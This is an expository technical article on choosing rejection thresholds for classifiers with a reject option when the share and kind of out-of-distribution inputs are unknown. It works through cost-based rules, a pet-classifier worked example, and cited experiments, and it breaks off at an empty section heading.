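# Setting rejection thresholds when the share of novel inputs is unknown

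## A classifier that may decline, and the mixed inputs it meets

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might sort pet photographs by breed, or brain recordings into normal and abnormal. Most classifiers always answer, even when the answer is close to a guess. A classifier with a reject option can also decline, and the input then goes elsewhere, often to a human expert. Researchers were already studying this idea in 1970, according to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021).

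The system usually computes a score for each input, with a higher score meaning more reason for doubt, and rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces errors but sends more work to the experts. If every input resembled the training data, the operator would only have to weigh errors against workload when setting the threshold. In practice, some inputs do not resemble it, and the operator seldom knows how many.

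### Two reasons to decline

Hendrickx and colleagues' survey distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines ambiguity rejection as rejection where the right label is itself unclear, and novelty rejection as rejection where there was little or no training data. Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a classifier that tells lions from tigers. It has reason to reject a murky picture of a tiger as ambiguous, and a picture of a leopard or a car as novel, since neither label would be right for those.

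A known input comes from the same distribution as the training data, while a novel input comes from outside that distribution, typically from a class that is not among the classifier's labels. Researchers call known inputs "in-distribution" (ID) and novel inputs "out-of-distribution" (OOD).

The two reasons call for different checks, and an experiment on electroencephalography (EEG, the recording of electrical activity at the scalp) shows how much they differ. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, built a classifier that labels two-second stretches of hospital EEG as normal or abnormal. To make novel inputs, they resampled the test recordings at 200 Hz, twice the rate the classifier expects, so the signals looked too smooth. Unlike most novel inputs, these still have a correct label, so accuracy can be measured on them. The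 classifier was right on 80.5% of the original stretches and on 67.5% of the originals and altered copies combined.

One check used the classifier's own confidence and rejected any answer with less than a 60% estimated chance of being right. On the originals alone, it raised accuracy to 83.8%, and the classifier still answered 88.1% of inputs. On the mixture it barely helped, and accuracy reached only 69.3%. The other check was a separate model of ordinary EEG. It rejected almost all the altered copies and brought accuracy on the mixture back to 80.7%, but it barely helped with hard originals. With both checks, accuracy was 84.1% whether or not the altered copies were included.

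However, resampling to 200 Hz is an easy change to detect. The novelty check scored 0.99 at telling the resampled copies from the originals, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.60 when Bomatter and Gouk instead filtered out a little more of the slow activity.

### One task instead of two

Kim and colleagues argued that detecting likely errors and detecting novel inputs are a single task, which they named unknown detection. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, renamed it selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data, or SCOD, to emphasize the classifier's job. The system should accept the inputs it would classify correctly and reject the rest. Confusing a misclassified known input with a novel one does no harm, since it should reject both.

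That regrouping changes which scores look good. Xia and Bouganis compared a classifier's top probability with the energy score, a popular novelty detector computed from the raw class scores. They set each threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified known images. The energy score accepted 35% of novel images on average, compared with 43% for the top probability. But it also accepted 70% of the misclassified known images, compared with 52%. An operator who considered only novel images would have chosen the energy score and accepted more wrong answers.

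In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) similarly count as failures both the novel inputs that a system accepts and the known inputs that it accepts but misclassifies. Their opening example is a fire and smoke detector that must not raise the alarm over fog or steam. The failure rate among accepted inputs is the fraction that are novel or misclassified.

### The deployment mixture and the novel share

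The deployment mixture is the stream of inputs a classifier receives in use. The novel share, π, is the fraction of these inputs that are novel, and the remaining 1−π are known. If a pet classifier receives 1,000 photographs and 100 of them show cars, foxes or furniture, π is 0.1.

The ISIC 2019 challenge is a public test of skin-lesion classifiers. Its training images cover eight diagnoses, and its test set adds an "unknown" category. According to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, 2,047 of the 8,238 test images fall in that category, a novel share of just under 25%. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* uses the same test set but leaves those images out, which makes the novel share zero, so accuracies measured on the two versions are not directly comparable.

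Unlike the organisers of a challenge, who add the novel images themselves, a clinic cannot count them. Xia and Bouganis remark that practitioners do not control the proportion of novel inputs and are likely to know very little about it. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, add that it often drifts over time. The kind of novel input is also uncertain, and some kinds are harder to detect than others. For example, foxes are much harder to tell from dogs than furniture is.

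### From an input to a decision

Two quantities describe an input x for the purpose of rejection.

The error probability r(x) is the chance that the classifier's answer is wrong if x is a known input. Suppose a photograph shows a dog that could be a husky or a malamute, and 30% of known dogs that look exactly like this are malamutes. If the classifier answers "husky", r(x) is 0.3. The estimate of r may be low even for a photograph of a car, which is not a known input, because the classifier must divide all its probability among pet breeds and may give most of it to one.

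The novelty ratio g(x) is the probability of x among novel inputs divided by its probability among known inputs. A picture that is nine times as probable among novel inputs as among known ones has g = 9. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, set g to infinity where the probability among known inputs is zero.

The odds that x is novel are g(x) multiplied by π/(1−π), so a large g alone does not make an input probably novel. If g(x) = 9 and 10% of inputs are novel, the odds are even. If only 1% are novel, the chance that x is novel is about one in twelve.

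The combined score joins the two quantities:

s(x) = r(x) + w · g(x)

Here w is a weight, and the system rejects x when s(x) exceeds the threshold. Franc and colleagues proved in 2023 that the best rejection rule has this form. The weight and threshold together form the operating point, which determines what the system accepts. Li and colleagues instead use separate thresholds for novelty and for likely error, and an input must pass both. An input that is somewhat novel and somewhat likely to be misclassified can pass both checks, though a combined score might reject it because it adds the two doubts together.

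Two rates describe an operating point without reference to π. The known acceptance rate is the fraction of known inputs the system accepts, and the novel acceptance rate is the fraction of novel inputs it wrongly accepts. Some operators also have a rejection budget, the largest fraction of all deployment inputs they can reject, perhaps because the number of experts on duty is limited. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) includes such a budget in its problem statement. Because the budget covers both known and novel inputs, whether an operating point stays within it depends on the novel share.

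### What the operator has to work with

The operator always has labelled known inputs, which are examples of the right kind with the right answers attached. By holding some of them back from training, the operator can measure the known acceptance rate and the errors among accepted known inputs. The same examples also provide an estimate of r. A neural classifier usually ends in a softmax, which turns raw class scores into probabilities that sum to one. Franc and colleagues (2024) estimate r as one minus the largest of these probabilities.

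Estimating g is harder, because it requires knowing something about novel inputs. The 2024 paper proves that no learning method that uses only known inputs and makes no assumptions about the distributions can be guaranteed to come arbitrarily close to the best SCOD rule, however many examples it has. Methods that use only known inputs therefore rely on an assumption about what novel inputs look like, whether or not their designers state it.

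The operator may also have an unlabelled sample of the deployment mixture, which can be collected simply by recording inputs while the classifier is in use. Narasimhan and colleagues give a method for each case. One needs only known inputs and an existing novelty detector, and the other also uses an unlabelled "wild" sample of known and novel inputs. With such a sample, the operator can measure how many deployment inputs a given operating point rejects, but cannot tell which of them were novel or which accepted answers were wrong. The novel share may also change after the sample is recorded.

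Without deployment labels, then, the operator cannot simply count the novel acceptance rate or the failure rate among accepted inputs.

### The same symbols with different meanings

Some papers on SCOD use a symbol for the share of inputs that are novel, and others for the share that are not. When 10% of inputs are novel, Franc and colleagues write π = 0.1, while Xia and Bouganis write α = 0.9. Other symbols also change meaning between papers.

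| Paper | Symbol for the share | What it measures | Other traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and Bouganis | α | known inputs (1−π) | g is the accept-or-reject function; β is a relative cost |
| Narasimhan and colleagues | π*_in | known inputs (1−π) | r is the rejector; a "false positive" is a rejected known input |
| Franc and colleagues, 2023 | π | novel inputs | a "false positive" is an accepted novel input |
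| Franc and colleagues, 2024 | π_O | novel inputs | α is the relative cost of accepting a novel input |

It is easy to mistake α for the share of novel inputs, and doing so can reverse a finding. Xia and Bouganis report that the plain top-probability score does best at high α, which means on streams with few novel inputs. A reader who made this mistake would conclude that it does best on streams with many.

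### Four groups of inputs

In an invented numerical example of these definitions, the inputs to a pet classifier fall into four groups, and all inputs within a group have the same r and g.

| Group | Share of known inputs | Share of novel inputs | Error probability r | Novelty ratio g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (familiar, easy) | 70% | 5% | 0.02 | 0.071 |
| B (familiar, hard) | 20% | 15% | 0.30 | 0.75 |
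| C (unusual, easy) | 8% | 30% | 0.05 | 3.75 |
| D (strange) | 2% | 50% | 0.40 | 25 |

Group A holds clear portraits of common breeds and an occasional wolf that looks like a husky. Group B holds ordinary pictures of breeds that resemble one another. Group C holds pictures with an odd pose or setting but an easily recognizable breed. In group D, hardly anything is easy to recognize. The novelty ratio is the third column divided by the second, so for D it is 50/2 = 25.

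Group A has the lowest error probability r and the lowest novelty ratio g, and D has the highest of both, so A always scores lowest and D highest. The order of B and C depends on the weight, because B has six times C's error probability but a fifth of its novelty ratio. With a weight of 0.02, the scores of A, B, C and D are 0.021, 0.315, 0.125 and 0.90, and a threshold of 0.2 accepts A and C. With a weight of 0.2, the scores are 0.034, 0.45, 0.80 and 5.4, and a threshold of 0.6 accepts A and B.

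Choosing between such operating points takes a price for each outcome. In the cost-based model of Franc and colleagues (2023), the operator sets a cost for a wrong answer, for answering a novel input, for rejecting a known input and for rejecting a novel one. They concede that this is difficult in practice, because the costs often come in different units. For the pet classifier the costs are:

- 1 for a wrong answer on a known input
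- 1 for answering a novel input
- 0.25 for rejecting a known input
- 0 for rejecting a novel input

The penalty for a needless referral is a quarter of the penalty for a mistake, and there is no penalty for referring a car to a person, since a person should handle it.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs are novel and the system uses the operating point that accepts A and B. It accepts 810 of the 900 known inputs (90%) and 20 of the 100 novel ones (20%). On average it gives 66.6 wrong answers to known inputs, 12.6 in A and 54 in B. Adding the 20 accepted novel inputs gives 86.6 failures among 830 accepted inputs, a failure rate of 10.4%. The system rejects 170 inputs (17%), 90 of them known. The total cost of 109.1 consists of 66.6 for wrong answers to known inputs, 20 for accepted novel inputs and 22.5 for rejected known inputs.

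## How the best threshold depends on the share and kind of novel inputs

When 10% of inputs are novel, accepting groups A and B costs the pet classifier's operator 109.1 per 1,000 inputs. Rejecting group B too would lower the cost to 85.1. Group B contains 180 known photographs, 54 of which the classifier gets wrong, and 15 novel ones, so answering them all costs 69, while referring them to a person costs 45. Repeating this comparison for every input gives the lowest-cost rejection rule for any share and any kind of novel input.

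### Comparing the two decisions at one input

Franc and colleagues write three of the operator's four costs as ε1, ε2 and ε3, and fix the fourth, for a wrong answer to a known input, at 1.

| Event | Symbol | Cost in the pet example |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a known input | ε1 | 0.25 |
| Answering a novel input | ε2 | 1 |
| Rejecting a novel input | ε3 | 0 |

The costs can take any values as long as answering a novel input costs more than rejecting it (ε2 > ε3).

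The decision at one input does not change the cost at any other, so the operator can look for the cheapest decision at each x separately. Let p_K(x) be the probability of x among known inputs and p_N(x) its probability among novel inputs. In a stream with novel share π, x arrives as a known input with probability (1−π)·p_K(x) and as a novel input with probability π·p_N(x). The expected costs of the two decisions are:

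- answering: (1−π)·p_K(x)·r(x) + π·p_N(x)·ε2
- rejecting: (1−π)·p_K(x)·ε1 + π·p_N(x)·ε3

The system should reject x when answering costs more. Subtracting the second line from the first, and dividing by (1−π)·p_K(x), turns this condition into

r(x) + (ε2−ε3) · π/(1−π) · g(x) > ε1

because g(x) is p_N(x) divided by p_K(x). This is the combined score with the weight w = (ε2−ε3)·π/(1−π) and the threshold ε1. If the two sides are equal, both decisions cost the same and the operator can take either.

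Answering a novel input incurs a loss of ε2 whatever the label, so the classifier's choice of label affects only r(x). The best label is therefore the one with the lowest expected loss among known inputs, which does not depend on π. When the share of novel inputs changes, the operator has to change the rejection rule but does not have to retrain the classifier.

In the pet example, the better decision for group C depends on the novel share. When 10% of 1,000 inputs are novel, group C receives 72 known photographs and 30 novel ones. Answering them all has a cost of 33.6 (3.6 for wrong answers to known inputs and 30 for the novel ones), and rejecting them all has a cost of 18. When 2% are novel, group C receives about 78 known photographs and 6 novel ones, and the cost is 9.9 for answering and 19.6 for rejecting. Rejecting is therefore better at 10% and answering is better at 2%, even though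 the photographs look the same in both streams and the classifier is equally confident about them.

The odds that x is novel, π/(1−π)·g(x), equal the number of novel inputs that look like x for each known input that does. For group C, the odds are 30/72, or 0.42, when the share of novel inputs is 10%, and 0.08 when it is 2%. Since a referral costs 0.25 and r is 0.05 in group C, answering is worthwhile as long as the odds are below 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20, which means fewer than one novel photograph for every five known ones.

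Only the difference ε2−ε3 matters, and it multiplies the odds π/(1−π). If the loss from answering a novel input were 10 instead of 1, the best rule would be the one that is now best at ten times the odds. An operator who knows the share of novel inputs exactly but can only roughly estimate the loss from answering one is therefore still uncertain about the weight.

Narasimhan and colleagues independently derived the same linear form. They reject x when (1−c_in−c_out)·r(x) + c_out·g(x) exceeds c_in, where c_in is the penalty for rejecting a known input and c_out the penalty for accepting a novel one. The formula omits the share of novel inputs, π, because they treat it as part of the penalties. The share enters explicitly when they add a rejection budget, which is equivalent to adding a penalty λ for every rejected input. The penalty for rejecting known inputs then becomes λ(1−π), and the penalty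 for accepting novel inputs falls by λπ, because accepting an input uses none of the budget. The share therefore affects both the weight on g(x) and the threshold.

### Chow's rule and where it stops working

If π is 0, the weight is also 0, so ε2 and ε3 have no effect and the system rejects x when r(x) exceeds ε1. This is Chow's rule, which C. Chow published in 1970. In the pet example, it accepts groups A and C and rejects B and D, whose error probabilities are 0.30 and 0.40.

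Chow's rule requires only a good estimate of r, and operators usually apply it by setting a threshold on the classifier's top softmax probability. This can fail badly on novel inputs, because r may be low for them too. Suppose a photograph has a 90% chance of showing a wolf, 9% a husky and 1% a malamute, and "wolf" is not a listed class. Husky has nine tenths of the probability among the listed classes, so r is 0.1, well below a threshold of 0.25, and the photograph is accepted.

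Narasimhan and colleagues analysed this situation for a classifier whose training data lacked one of the classes it meets in use. In their example, all the known classes are equally probable for an input. The top softmax probability is then one divided by the number of known classes, whether the chance of the missing class is 1% or 99%. They proved that for every confidence threshold there is a distribution on which confidence-based rejection disagrees with the best rule. The proof covers the case where only novelty matters and wrong answers on known inputs are not penalised.

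### The boundary turns as the share changes

The rule can be drawn on a plot with g on the horizontal axis and r on the vertical axis, where each input is a point. Answering and rejecting are equally good along the straight line r = ε1 − w·g, and the system accepts the points below it. The line meets the vertical axis at ε1 and has slope −w.

At π = 0 the line is horizontal, which is Chow's rule. As π grows, the line tilts downwards from its fixed starting point, so the rule rejects more of the inputs with a high g. With the costs from the pet example, the line meets the horizontal axis at g = 24.75 when π is 1%, 2.25 when π is 10%, and 0.58 when π is 30%.

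Changing the threshold while keeping the weight fixed shifts the line without turning it, so tuning the threshold alone generally cannot give the best rule at every share. Two inputs with different values of g that both lie on the best boundary at a share of 5% get equal scores only if the weight is the right one for 5%. At 30%, the best boundary runs through other pairs of inputs, and the same score puts those in the wrong order. In the pet example, a weight of 0.2 scores group C higher than group B, so no threshold on that score accepts A and C without also accepting B.

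This difficulty arises only because the system has to catch likely errors as well as novel inputs. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that in pure novelty detection, the best score is always the novelty ratio g, and only the threshold varies. This holds whether the operator limits one kind of error or weighs the two against each other. It follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result by which no other score catches more novel inputs at the same rate of false alarms. If r were 0 for every pet photograph, the system would reject those with g above 24.75 when 1% of inputs are novel and above 2.25 when 10% are, but it would always rank the photographs in the same order.

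A synthetic example by Franc and colleagues illustrates how much performance can be lost by using a fixed weight. Each input is a single number, and the three known classes form bell curves centred at −1, 1 and 3. The novel inputs form a narrower bell curve, also centred at 3, so they overlap the third class. A quarter of the inputs are novel. Each method had to accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of novel ones, while making as few errors as possible on the known inputs it accepted.

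| Score | Error rate on accepted known inputs |
|---|---|
| Novelty ratio g alone | 15.7% |
| r plus 0.2 times g | 14.3% |
| r plus g with a freely chosen weight | 13.3% |
| Error probability r alone | cannot meet the requirement |

The error probability alone is not enough for rejecting novel inputs because most of them lie near 3, where the classifier is quite reliable on known inputs. At 3, it misclassifies only about 9% of known inputs, but novel inputs are about five times as probable as known ones.

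In this example, r and g were known exactly. The gain was much smaller with estimated scores on real images. Franc and colleagues also tested a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using photographs from the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 as novel inputs. Combining a novelty score with the top softmax probability gave an error rate of 0.652% on accepted known inputs, compared with 0.665% for the better of the two scores alone.

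Rearranging the rule gives a way around the fixed weight. An input with r(x) below ε1 is worth answering as long as

(ε2−ε3) · π/(1−π) ≤ (ε1−r(x)) / g(x)

The right-hand side does not contain π, so each such input has its own switch point, a share below which the system should answer it and above which it should reject it. Raising the share can therefore only remove inputs from the accepted set. An operator who has settled the referral cost ε1 could rank inputs by this ratio instead of by a weighted sum, and moving one threshold would then adjust exactly for changes in the share. The accuracy of the ranking would still depend on the estimates of r and g.

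### Switch points in the pet example

The switch points of the four groups follow from their values of r and g.

| Group | ε1−r | Novelty ratio g | Odds π/(1−π) at the switch | Novel share at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.23 | 0.071 | 3.22 | 76% |
| B | −0.05 | 0.75 | none | rejected at every share |
| C | 0.20 | 3.75 | 0.053 | 5.1% |
| D | −0.15 | 25 | none | rejected at every share |

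When less than 5.1% of inputs are novel, the best rule accepts groups A and C. Between 5.1% and 76% it accepts only A, and above 76% it rejects everything. The system should reject group B at every share, because B's error probability of 0.30 already exceeds the referral cost of 0.25, and novel inputs can only make answering worse.

Crossing a switch point can change the workload a lot while barely changing the cost. When 5.1% of inputs are novel, accepting A and C has the same cost as accepting only A, but the system rejects 24% of all inputs in the first case and 33% in the second. The jump is this large because the example has only four groups. In a real stream, r and g usually vary from input to input, so the boundary moves gradually.

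The switch points also depend on the costs. If answering a novel input cost 10, group C would stop being worth answering at a novel share of 0.5% instead of 5.1%, and group A at 24% instead of 76%. Raising the referral cost from 0.25 to 0.38 makes group B worth answering at low shares and changes the order in which groups drop out. Group C then drops out at 8.1% and group B at 9.6%, so between those shares the lowest-cost rule accepts A and B but not C. A score with a weight of 0.02 cannot produce that rule at any threshold, because it ranks C ahead of B. At the original referral cost, the same weight works, and the operator can adjust to the share by lowering the threshold.

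### What a fixed rule costs

A fixed rejection rule accepts a constant fraction of known inputs and a constant fraction of novel inputs, whatever the share π of novel inputs. Its average loss per known input and its average loss per novel input are therefore also constant, so its total loss is linear in π.

For the rule that accepts A and C, wrong answers cost 0.018 per known input, 0.014 of it in A and 0.004 in C. The rule also rejects 22% of known inputs at 0.25 each, which adds 0.055 and makes 0.073. It accepts 35% of novel inputs at a cost of 1 each. Accepting only A costs 0.089 per known input and 0.05 per novel input. The total costs per input are:

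- accepting A and C: 0.073(1−π) + 0.35π
- accepting only A: 0.089(1−π) + 0.05π
- accepting nothing: 0.25(1−π)

Per 1,000 inputs this comes to:

| Novel share | Accept A and C | Accept only A | Accept nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.0 | 89.0 | 250.0 |
| 2% | 78.5 | 88.2 | 245.0 |
| 10% | 100.7 | 85.1 | 225.0 |
| 30% | 156.1 | 77.3 | 175.0 |
| 80% | 294.6 | 57.8 | 50.0 |

When 30% of inputs are novel, the rule that is best at low shares has a loss of 0.156 per input, about twice the 0.077 from accepting only A. The opposite mistake, accepting only A when no novel inputs arrive, raises the loss less, from 0.073 to 0.089. The two mistakes differ so much because also accepting C lets in an extra 30% of the novel inputs and reduces the loss by only 0.016 per known input.

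At each share, the lowest line gives the lowest cost the operator can reach. This cost rises from 73.0 per 1,000 inputs at a share of zero to a peak of 87.0 at 5.1%. It then falls because rejecting a novel input costs nothing in this example, so replacing a known input with a novel one tends to save money. The falling cost does not mean that the classifier is doing better, since at a share of 80% the cheapest choice is to switch it off.

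### Far and near novelty

All the switch points so far assume one kind of novelty, in which half of the novel inputs fall in group D and 30% in group C. Researchers often distinguish near novelty, which resembles the known classes, from far novelty, which does not. For a pet classifier, foxes and wolves are near and furniture is far. Suppose that 0, 5, 5 and 90% of far novel inputs fall in groups A, B, C and D, compared with 40, 30, 20 and 10% of near novel inputs. The known inputs, the classifier and the costs stay the same.

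| Kind of novelty | g in A, B, C, D | Accept A and C | Accept only A | Accept nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 0.071, 0.75, 3.75, 25 | below 5.1% | 5.1% to 76% | above 76% |
| Far | 0, 0.25, 0.625, 45 | below 24% | above 24% | never |
| Near | 0.57, 1.5, 2.5, 5 | below 7.4% | 7.4% to 28.7% | above 28.7% |

With far novelty, almost all novel inputs land in group D, which the system rejects anyway, so group C remains worth answering until nearly a quarter of the stream is novel. Group A receives none and is worth answering at any share. With near novelty, group C stops being worth answering when 7.4% of the stream is novel, and even the clear portraits in group A include too many foxes and wolves to be worth answering when the share is above 28.7%.

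Near novelty can make a group drop out later rather than earlier. Group C stays in until the novel share reaches 7.4% with near novelty but only until 5.1% with the original mix, because the original mix puts more of its novel inputs there. The overall similarity between novel and known inputs affects when a group drops out only by changing how many novel inputs land in it.

The share and kind of novelty affect the rule only through the product π·p_N(x), the rate at which novel inputs that look like x arrive. In group C, the limit for answering is always one novel input for every five known ones. The original mix reaches this limit at a novel share of 5.1%, near novelty at 7.4%, and far novelty at 24%. At a share of 6%, an operator should therefore answer group C if the novelty is near or far but reject it under the original mix, so knowing the share alone is not enough.

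The operator can choose the best rule from the share of novel inputs alone only when that share is small. In the worst case for group C, every novel input lands there, and the best rule stops accepting the group at a share of 1.6%. In the worst case for group A, it stops accepting A at 13.9%. Below 1.6%, the best rule therefore accepts A and C whatever the novel inputs look like, and up to 13.9% it is safe to accept A. At higher shares, the operator also needs some idea of what kind of novel inputs to expect.

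The lowest cost the operator can reach also depends on the kind of novelty. When 10% of inputs are novel, the best rules cost 70.7 per 1,000 inputs with far novelty, 85.1 with the original mix and 120.1 with near novelty. At 30%, the costs are 62.3, 77.3 and 175.0, and the last is the cost of rejecting everything.

Experiments on images suggest that a novelty score helps more with far novelty than with near novelty. Li and colleagues took a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 and tried many novelty scores alongside its top softmax probability. They measured the failure rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all levels of known acceptance. The best added score lowered this average from 0.202 to 0.196 with near novelty (photographs of other everyday objects), and from 0.368 to 0.313 with far novelty (which included handwritten digits, house numbers and textures). The best thresholds were also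 much stricter for one near set than for one far set.

A novelty score that helps with one kind of novel input can hurt with another. Narasimhan and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers, which sort photographs into a thousand everyday classes, on test sets in which half the images were novel. They compared the top softmax probability alone with a combined rule that added a novelty score computed from known inputs only. They measured a failure rate, averaged over rejection rates, that weighted accepted novel inputs three times as heavily as wrong answers. The combined rule reduced the failure rate from 0.241 to 0.145 when the novel images were celebrity faces, but raised it from 0.325 to 0.378 on ImageNet-O, another set of images from outside the known classes. The score stands in for g, and it can fit some kinds of novelty much better than others.

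### Known classes in an unfamiliar form

A blurred photograph of a husky is hard to place in this scheme. It is novel by the definition used so far, because it does not come from the training distribution. But its correct label is on the classifier's list, and the classifier may well predict it. The cost-based rule still treats that correct answer as a failure and assigns it the cost ε2, because the input is novel.

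Paplhám and colleagues point out that the usual tests of novelty detection measure only how well a detector separates inputs from the known and novel distributions. The tests treat a new class, a corrupted image and a change of setting alike. The novelty ratio depends only on how probable an input is under the two distributions, not on whether the classifier's answer is right. Paplhám and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the best novelty detector rejects the region where training data are sparse, while the rule that minimizes errors rejects a different region, where the outcomes are noisy.

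If the operator wants right answers on blurred photographs, the blurred photographs should count as known. The form of the rule stays the same, but three of its ingredients change:

- π counts only the inputs that have no correct label on the list.
- The novelty ratio g compares novel inputs with all known ones, blurred ones included, so it falls wherever blurred photographs are common.
- The error probability r becomes the average over sharp and blurred photographs that look like x.

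Suppose 1,000 inputs consist of 900 sharp photographs of known breeds and 100 blurred ones, and group C contains 72 of the sharp photographs and 60 of the blurred ones. If the blurred photographs count as novel, answering group C gives a loss of 63.6 and rejecting it gives a loss of 18, so the system should reject it. If they count as known and the classifier is right on 80% of them, answering gives a loss of 15.6 (3.6 from errors on sharp photographs and 12 from errors on blurred ones) and rejecting all 132 gives a loss of 33, so the system should answer. If they count as known but the classifier is right on only half of them, answering gives a loss of 33.6 and rejecting is again slightly better.

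Treating blurred photographs as a separate group with their own losses gives the same result. The expected loss from answering one is the classifier's error rate on blurred photographs, and the loss from rejecting one is 0.25, the loss for a needless referral. When the error rate is below 25%, answering has the lower expected loss, which violates the assumption that ε2 is larger than ε3. The weight on that group's novelty ratio then becomes negative, so signs of blur count in favour of answering.

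In practice, r is hard to estimate. Held-out examples from the training distribution don't show how often the classifier errs on blurred photographs, and its confidence may not fall as its accuracy does. In Bomatter and Gouk's EEG experiment, the classifier was right on only about 54.5% of the resampled copies, judging by its accuracy on originals and copies combined. At a referral cost of 0.25, the system should reject such inputs even if they count as known, and the novelty check caught them. A novelty score can therefore help identify shifted known inputs for which the estimate of r is unreliable. If the operator has labelled examples of the shift, measuring r on them is better, because rejecting by novelty score also rejects shifted inputs that the classifier gets right.

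## What happens when a threshold is used on a different mixture

Suppose the operator tests the pet classifier on a collection in which 1% of the photographs are novel. The lowest-cost rule for that collection accepts groups A and C, and 2.75% of the accepted photographs are failures. When the operator puts the rule into use, 30% of the incoming photographs are novel, and the failure rate among accepted photographs rises to 18.1%, although the classifier is the same and the photographs in each group look as they did before.

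### A formula for the failure rate

The failure rate among accepted inputs depends on the novel share π and on three rates:

- a_K, the known acceptance rate
- a_N, the novel acceptance rate
- e, the error rate on accepted known inputs

As a fraction of the whole stream, the system accepts (1−π)·a_K known inputs and π·a_N novel ones. It gives a wrong answer to a fraction e of the accepted known inputs, and every accepted novel input is a failure. Therefore

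failure rate = ((1−π)·a_K·e + π·a_N) / ((1−π)·a_K + π·a_N)

The rule that accepts A and C has a_K = 78%, a_N = 35% and e = 2.3%. If 1% of 1,000 inputs are novel, it accepts 772.2 known photographs, 17.8 of them with a wrong answer, and 3.5 novel ones, for a total of 21.3 failures among 775.7 accepted inputs. If 30% are novel, it accepts 546 known photographs, 12.6 of them with a wrong answer, and 105 novel ones, for a total of 117.6 failures among 651 accepted inputs.

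Dividing the top and bottom by (1−π)·a_K gives a shorter form:

failure rate = 1 − (1−e) / (1 + π/(1−π) · a_N/a_K)

The ratio a_N/a_K determines how quickly the failure rate grows with the share of novel inputs. The ratio is 0.45 for accepting A and C, so when the share is small, each extra percentage point of novel inputs adds about 0.45 points to the failure rate. For accepting A alone, the ratio is only 0.07.

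| Novel share | Accept A and C | Accept A and B | Accept only A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.31% | 8.22% | 2.00% |
| 1% | 2.75% | 8.43% | 2.07% |
| 10% | 6.95% | 10.43% | 2.77% |
| 30% | 18.06% | 16.20% | 4.91% |

An operator who has promised a failure rate of at most 5% can accept A and C as long as the novel share stays below 5.9%, and A alone up to 30.7%. Which of two rules fails less often can also depend on the novel share. Accepting A and C fails a third as often as accepting A and B when 1% of inputs are novel, but more often when the share is above about 23%. An operator who compares the rules at only one share may therefore choose the one that fails more often in use.

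### Three kinds of change

A deployment mixture can differ from the test mixture in its novel share, its kind of novelty, or its known inputs. The table shows the results of applying the rule that accepts A and C to a stream with a 10% novel share, and then to streams that each have one of these changes. As before, foxes and wolves are the near novelty and furniture is the far novelty.

| Stream | a_K | e | a_N | Failure rate | Rejected |
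|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% novel, original mix | 78% | 2.3% | 35% | 6.95% | 26.3% |
| 30% novel, original mix | 78% | 2.3% | 35% | 18.06% | 34.9% |
| 10% novel, near | 78% | 2.3% | 60% | 10.00% | 23.8% |
| 10% novel, far | 78% | 2.3% | 5% | 3.00% | 29.3% |
| 10% novel, new camera | 65% | 5.0% | 28% | 9.34% | 38.7% |

If only the share of novel inputs changes, a_K, a_N and e stay the same because each describes only one kind of input, but every figure that pools the two kinds changes. The system rejects 22.4% of the stream at a 1% share and 34.9% at a 30% share, so a threshold that meets a 25% rejection budget on the test collection can exceed it in use. Novel photographs make up 2.9% of what the experts receive at a 1% share, compared with 56% at a 30% share.

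If the kind of novelty changes, a_N changes but the two rates for known inputs do not. The number of rejections can then be misleading. With near novelty, the system accepts more of the foxes, so it rejects fewer photographs than before while the failure rate rises from 6.95% to 10%.

Real classifiers show large differences of this sort. In *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on some of the categories in three plankton collections and held out the rest as novel. Some of the novel images showed organisms, and others showed things like bubbles, fibres and beads. The team measured the share of images of each type that received a top softmax probability of at least 0.90, which is the acceptance rate at that threshold.

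| Collection | Known images accepted | Novel organisms accepted | Bubbles, fibres and other non-targets accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYKE-ZooScan (Baltic zooplankton) | 89.2% | 24.4% | 57.1% |
| SYKE-IFCB (Baltic phytoplankton) | 91.4% | 50.3% | 62.4% |
| ZooLake (a Swiss lake) | 91.6% | 38.8% | 37.7% |

On the ZooScan images, this threshold accepts bubbles and fibres at more than twice the rate it accepts unfamiliar organisms. In a stream where 10% of images are novel, novel images would make up 2.9% of the accepted images if they were all organisms and 6.6% if they were all bubbles and fibres. On ZooLake, the threshold accepts both kinds at about the same rate.

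The third kind of change is drift in the known inputs. In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) separate a classifier's errors on inputs like its training data, inputs from classes outside its label set, and inputs from known classes that have changed in appearance. They argue that a deployed classifier encounters all three, so they define the acceptance rate and the error rate over the whole shifted stream.

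The last row of the table above shows an invented case of drift. A new camera moves known photographs out of group A and into the other groups, and raises the classifier's error rate on group C from 5% to 15%. The system accepts fewer known photographs and misclassifies more of them. The same camera takes the novel photographs, so a_N also changes. It falls from 35% to 28%, but the failure rate still rises. In the EEG experiment described earlier, accuracy at a fixed confidence threshold also dropped sharply when resampled copies were added to the original recordings.

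### Measures that cannot reveal a bad threshold

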